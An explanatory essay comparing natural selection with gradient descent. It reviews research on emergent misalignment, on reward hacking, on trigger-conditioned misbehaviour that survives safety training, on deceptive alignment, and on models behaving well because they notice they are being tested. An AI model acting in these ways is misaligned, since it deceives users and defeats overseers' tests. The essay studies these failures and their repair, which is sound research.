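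High fitness doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people either. Harris shows that if the average benefit to humans varies smoothly with fitness and has no extreme values, it settles at the level the fittest programs provide. But if a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, even a vanishing share of such programs can outweigh the benefit from all the others.

The model leaves out communication and alliances between AI systems, and its programs can't change their strategy in response to what people do. So it can't show whether AI systems would evolve to cooperate with one another or with us. People also allocate the computing power throughout the model, although Harris expects this only "at least initially". If AI systems came to control that allocation, they would decide which traits were fit, and people could no longer make kindness an advantage.

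## Whether training an AI system can get stuck, and whether its history matters

Researchers can study AI training directly instead of arguing from human evolution. They can save a network at any stage, retrain copies in different ways and compare the results, much as Lenski's laboratory did with frozen bacteria.

### How gradient descent takes a step

A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Trainers give the network a batch of examples and calculate the loss, a number that is lower when the outputs are closer to what the trainers want. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

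new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If raising a weight from 0.50 to 0.51 would raise the loss by 0.02, the slope is 2. With a step size of 0.01, training lowers the weight by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, to 0.48. It adjusts all the weights at once and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Language models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In fine-tuning, they learn from a much smaller set of examples of how they should behave. In reinforcement learning, they produce their own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

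A loss landscape assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. Lower loss is better, so the equivalent of a fitness peak is a local minimum, a point from which every small change increases the loss.

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genotypes in a population, through random mutation | The weights of one network |
| What counts | How many offspring each carrier leaves | The loss on a batch of examples |
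| How a step happens | Fitter variants become more common | A calculation finds the slope for every weight, and all the weights shift slightly |
| Who sets the conditions | Nobody in nature, where climate, food, rivals and the organisms themselves all play a part | The trainers, who choose the examples and the objective |

Selection can act only on mutants that exist, whereas gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight without trying the changes out. But gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it is as short-sighted as selection. Each batch of training data gives a slightly different slope, and this noise moves the weights a little at random, much as genetic drift changes a small population.

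The largest difference is that trainers can change the objective whenever they like. Experimenters have done something similar with bacteria and digital organisms, but a wild population has to live in whatever environment it gets. A network at a local minimum for one objective is usually on a slope for another, so trainers can nearly always move it by switching objectives, though they still need an objective that measures what they want.

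### Saddle points and connected solutions

Suppose a network's loss depends on two weights, a and b, and equals (ab − 1)². When both are 0, the loss is 1, and changing either weight alone leaves it at 1. Raising both to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 0.98, but raising one to 0.1 and lowering the other to −0.1 increases it to about 1.02. The starting point is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Gradient descent would stay there if it started exactly there, but from 0.1 and 0.1 it escapes by increasing both weights until their product is 1.

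In 2014, Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that training a large network runs into saddle points far more often than poor local minima. Their reasoning resembles Fisher's objection to Wright. If each of 100 directions independently had an even chance of leading up or down, all 100 would lead up from only about 1 flat point in 10^30. The directions aren't independent, and near the bottom of the landscape most of them lead up, so most local minima should have a low loss.

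In 2018, two groups, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, compared networks that had learned the same task from different random starting weights. The loss rose steeply along a straight line between two such solutions, but the researchers found curved paths on which it stayed low almost all the way. The solutions lay in one connected region of low loss, like the ridges of high fitness that Gavrilets proposed for organisms.

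These findings make it unlikely that a large network gets stuck at a high loss because ridges surround it. They don't show that a network will move from one good solution to another. The researchers started with two solutions and searched for a path between them, whereas gradient descent has no slope to follow where the loss is constant.

Reinforcement learning can also get stuck, with or without ridges, because the model rarely tries a better approach. Suppose a model earns a reward of 0.5 with its usual approach and would earn 1 with a better one, which it tries once in a million attempts. In 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never tries the better approach, so training can't reinforce it. Similarly, natural selection can't favor a beneficial mutation that hasn't yet appeared in the population.

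### Why equal loss does not mean equal behaviour

Two networks can fit their training examples equally well and still behave differently on new ones. Suppose a tiny network sorts objects into two classes. Class A objects are red and round, and class B objects are blue and square. The network's output is

u × colour + v × shape

where colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape is +1 for round and −1 for square. The output should be +1 for class A and −1 for class B. The loss is then (u + v − 1)², so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is perfect.

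The slope is the same for u and v, so gradient descent changes them equally. If u starts at 0.6 and v at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If the starting values are swapped, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. Both networks have a loss of 0, and they are joined by a path along which the loss stays at 0. But for a blue, round object, the first network outputs −0.6 and puts it in class B because of its colour, while the second outputs +0.6 and puts it in class A because of its shape.

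If the trainers add blue, round objects to the examples and label them class A, the only perfect solution is u = 0 and v = 1, and both networks reach it despite their different histories. So new examples can correct a network that has learned the wrong rule, as long as the trainers know which examples to add.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discusses a similar case in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He reports that when colour and shape always go together in training, real networks consistently learn to sort by colour. His main concern is a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pass and do something else later. Such a model would have the same loss as one that really cares about what its trainers want.

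### High and low path dependence

When several solutions are equally good, the one a network ends up with may depend on its path through training. In Hubinger's account, high path dependence means that training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each learned first. Low path dependence means that similar runs all converge on essentially the same solution, usually the simplest one that fits the data.

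*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes the consequences for trainers. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is a good guide to the final model, and an early correction is likely to last. But two companies that follow nearly the same recipe could get models with different values. If path dependence is low, companies will get similar results, but a late change in training may remove a good disposition that had seemed stable.

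Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, many times on the same data, and some of the resulting models did equally well on the original task but differed greatly on new ones. Reinforcement learning also often succeeds in one run and fails in the next with identical settings. Other evidence suggests that history matters less. Some networks give poor answers to arithmetic problems for a long time and then settle on exactly the right method, whatever they were doing before. Gradient descent also tended to produce solutions similar to those found by choosing weights at random and keeping only the ones that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both possibilities quite plausible.

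The BERT result shows that the outcome is hard to predict, but not that it depends on earlier training. To show that it does, researchers have to change the earlier training and keep the later training the same. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* doubted that one answer holds for all training, and suggested that developers might choose methods with more or less path dependence as needed. This seems right, since a few extra examples were enough to turn one kind of training into the other in the small colour-and-shape network.

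### Whether models return to their pretraining

If a model's history matters, pretraining should matter most, because it uses far more data than any later training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. Their theory predicts that a little new training worsens a model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment training, the fit to the alignment data should worsen roughly 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data.

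They first tested whether going back is easier than going forward. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a copy of each after each third of the data. Then they trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forward), and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (back). Going back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but some of the differences were tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier models' answers were easier to predict.

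In a second test, the researchers trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers to questions, and then on between 100 and 2,000 bad ones. The models that had seen more good examples started out better but lost their good behaviour faster, and then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares this to a spring, which pulls back harder the further it stretches.

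This is the opposite of entrenchment, in which a change becomes harder to reverse as others build on it. More training in good behaviour did not protect it, at least in these small models. But the bad examples trained the models directly against the good behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that models drift back when later training is about something else. The levelling off may mean that a model had come close to its pretrained state, as Ji and colleagues believe, or just that it had learned the bad style about as well as it could.

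### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws and not mention them to the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when answering questions that had nothing to do with code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way on the same tests, and neither did models trained on examples where the user asked for the flawed code for teaching.

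The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Such percentages need some caution, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that they change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

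Different kinds of bad training data seem to have much the same effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which models fine-tuned on different narrow tasks came to represent misalignment internally in a similar way. The researchers argued that general misalignment is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than bad behaviour confined to one task. If so, path dependence is low in one respect, since training on different tasks can produce the same disposition. It would also explain why teaching a model one bad habit so easily teaches it others, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the cause as an open question.

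At first this disposition seemed very easy to reverse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites work showing several ways to realign a model quickly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model scored the answers.

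Misalignment rose sharply in the first phase and fell after only about 40 good examples. When the bad advice returned, the model stayed aligned. This looked like path dependence, because the same training had different effects the first and second time. But Rao and colleagues noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the very rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

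So most of the apparent immunity came from the length of the answers. Further training can still reverse the misalignment, and more bad training can bring it back. In this experiment the model's behaviour depended more on its latest training than on its history, although the researchers tested only one model.

Changing a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it, had a more mixed result. In the experiment with Llama, pushing this activity in a direction associated with honesty reduced misaligned answers only from 40.7% to between 21 and 24%. But the model did better on a separate test of honesty than it had before the bad training, so repairing one trait doesn't necessarily repair the rest.

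### What standard tests can miss

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that seem to have recovered from misalignment really have. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when told to write its answers in a format used in computer code, it gave about four misaligned answers in a thousand, roughly ten times the rate without the instruction. GPT-4o gave none before any fine-tuning.

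Four in a thousand is a small remainder, so the later training had clearly removed most of the problem. Mixing good and bad examples left much more of it. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on the standard test, but 22.3% were with the coding format. In another experiment, a fifth of the examples were recipes for poisoned fish dishes, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when they were bored on a fishing trip.

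A model can fit such a mixture by learning to behave badly only in certain contexts. If later training never includes those contexts, the bad behaviour never raises the loss, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. For the same reason, a disposition to help only those who help in return can survive a long period without use. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others, who trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger. Under some conditions, the misbehaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training to resist attempts to provoke it.

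An ordinary test can therefore miss the effects of a model's training history, and someone who doesn't know what was in the bad data would have little idea which prompts to try.

### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the trainers award it, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that models that learned to do this in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products also became misaligned in other ways. Dubiński and colleagues report that when Anthropic tried to correct this with safety training on conversations, the training eliminated misalignment in conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks.

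MacDiarmid's team got better results by telling the models during training that the exploit was permitted. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the models still learned to exploit the flaw. The team's explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character. On this account, cheating against instructions makes a model more like a bad character in general, which needn't happen when cheating is permitted.

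The rewarded behaviour was the same in both cases, so the reward alone did not determine which disposition the model acquired. This is hard to compare with natural selection, because bacteria cannot understand an explanation of why a trait is advantageous. The result supports the view that trainers could influence a model's values without repeating the history that produced human values. But the effect depends on associations the model learned in pretraining, so it is also evidence that a model's history matters.

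The permission can itself trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so, then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 21.6% of the time when another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6% of the time when it had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples helped reduce the figure from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's method uses a model's own answers and includes its reasoning, which may be partly why it worked so well. In a further experiment, an unwanted persona came back even under an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

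### Automated repair of ten failures

If trained models were often trapped in bad dispositions, attempts to correct them would tend to stall. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the widest test so far, in which AI agents looked for training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.

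Chen's agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on small models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score a method closed. If a model avoided deception 40% of the time before training and 88% afterwards, the method closed 80% of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. The best methods' results ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, with 82% for deception.

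For all ten failures, the improvements also appeared on tests the agents had not seen, and they held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. But when agents worked on only one test, the gains did not carry over to others. Like the blue, round objects, varied tests seem to matter because they rule out solutions that look good on one kind of example.

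None of these ten dispositions was a trap in the strict sense, because brief training improved all of them. It is less clear why sycophancy improved so much less than reward hacking. The training may have been too short, the small models may have lacked the knowledge to disagree with users, or the agents may not have found the right method. Incomplete improvement doesn't prove that training reached a local minimum, just as a poor design in an animal doesn't prove that a fitness valley blocks a better one.

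Chen and colleagues point out that correcting one failure can make another worse, so when they tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they required the agent to work on all ten together. In about 60 hours, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Claude Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

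It isn't known how long such repairs last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when a new disposition would be most likely to weaken. They also describe their tests as only proxies for how a model behaves in use. In the work on Claude, they sensibly rejected methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. But a model that had already noticed, and behaved well for that reason, would get the same score as one that had really changed.
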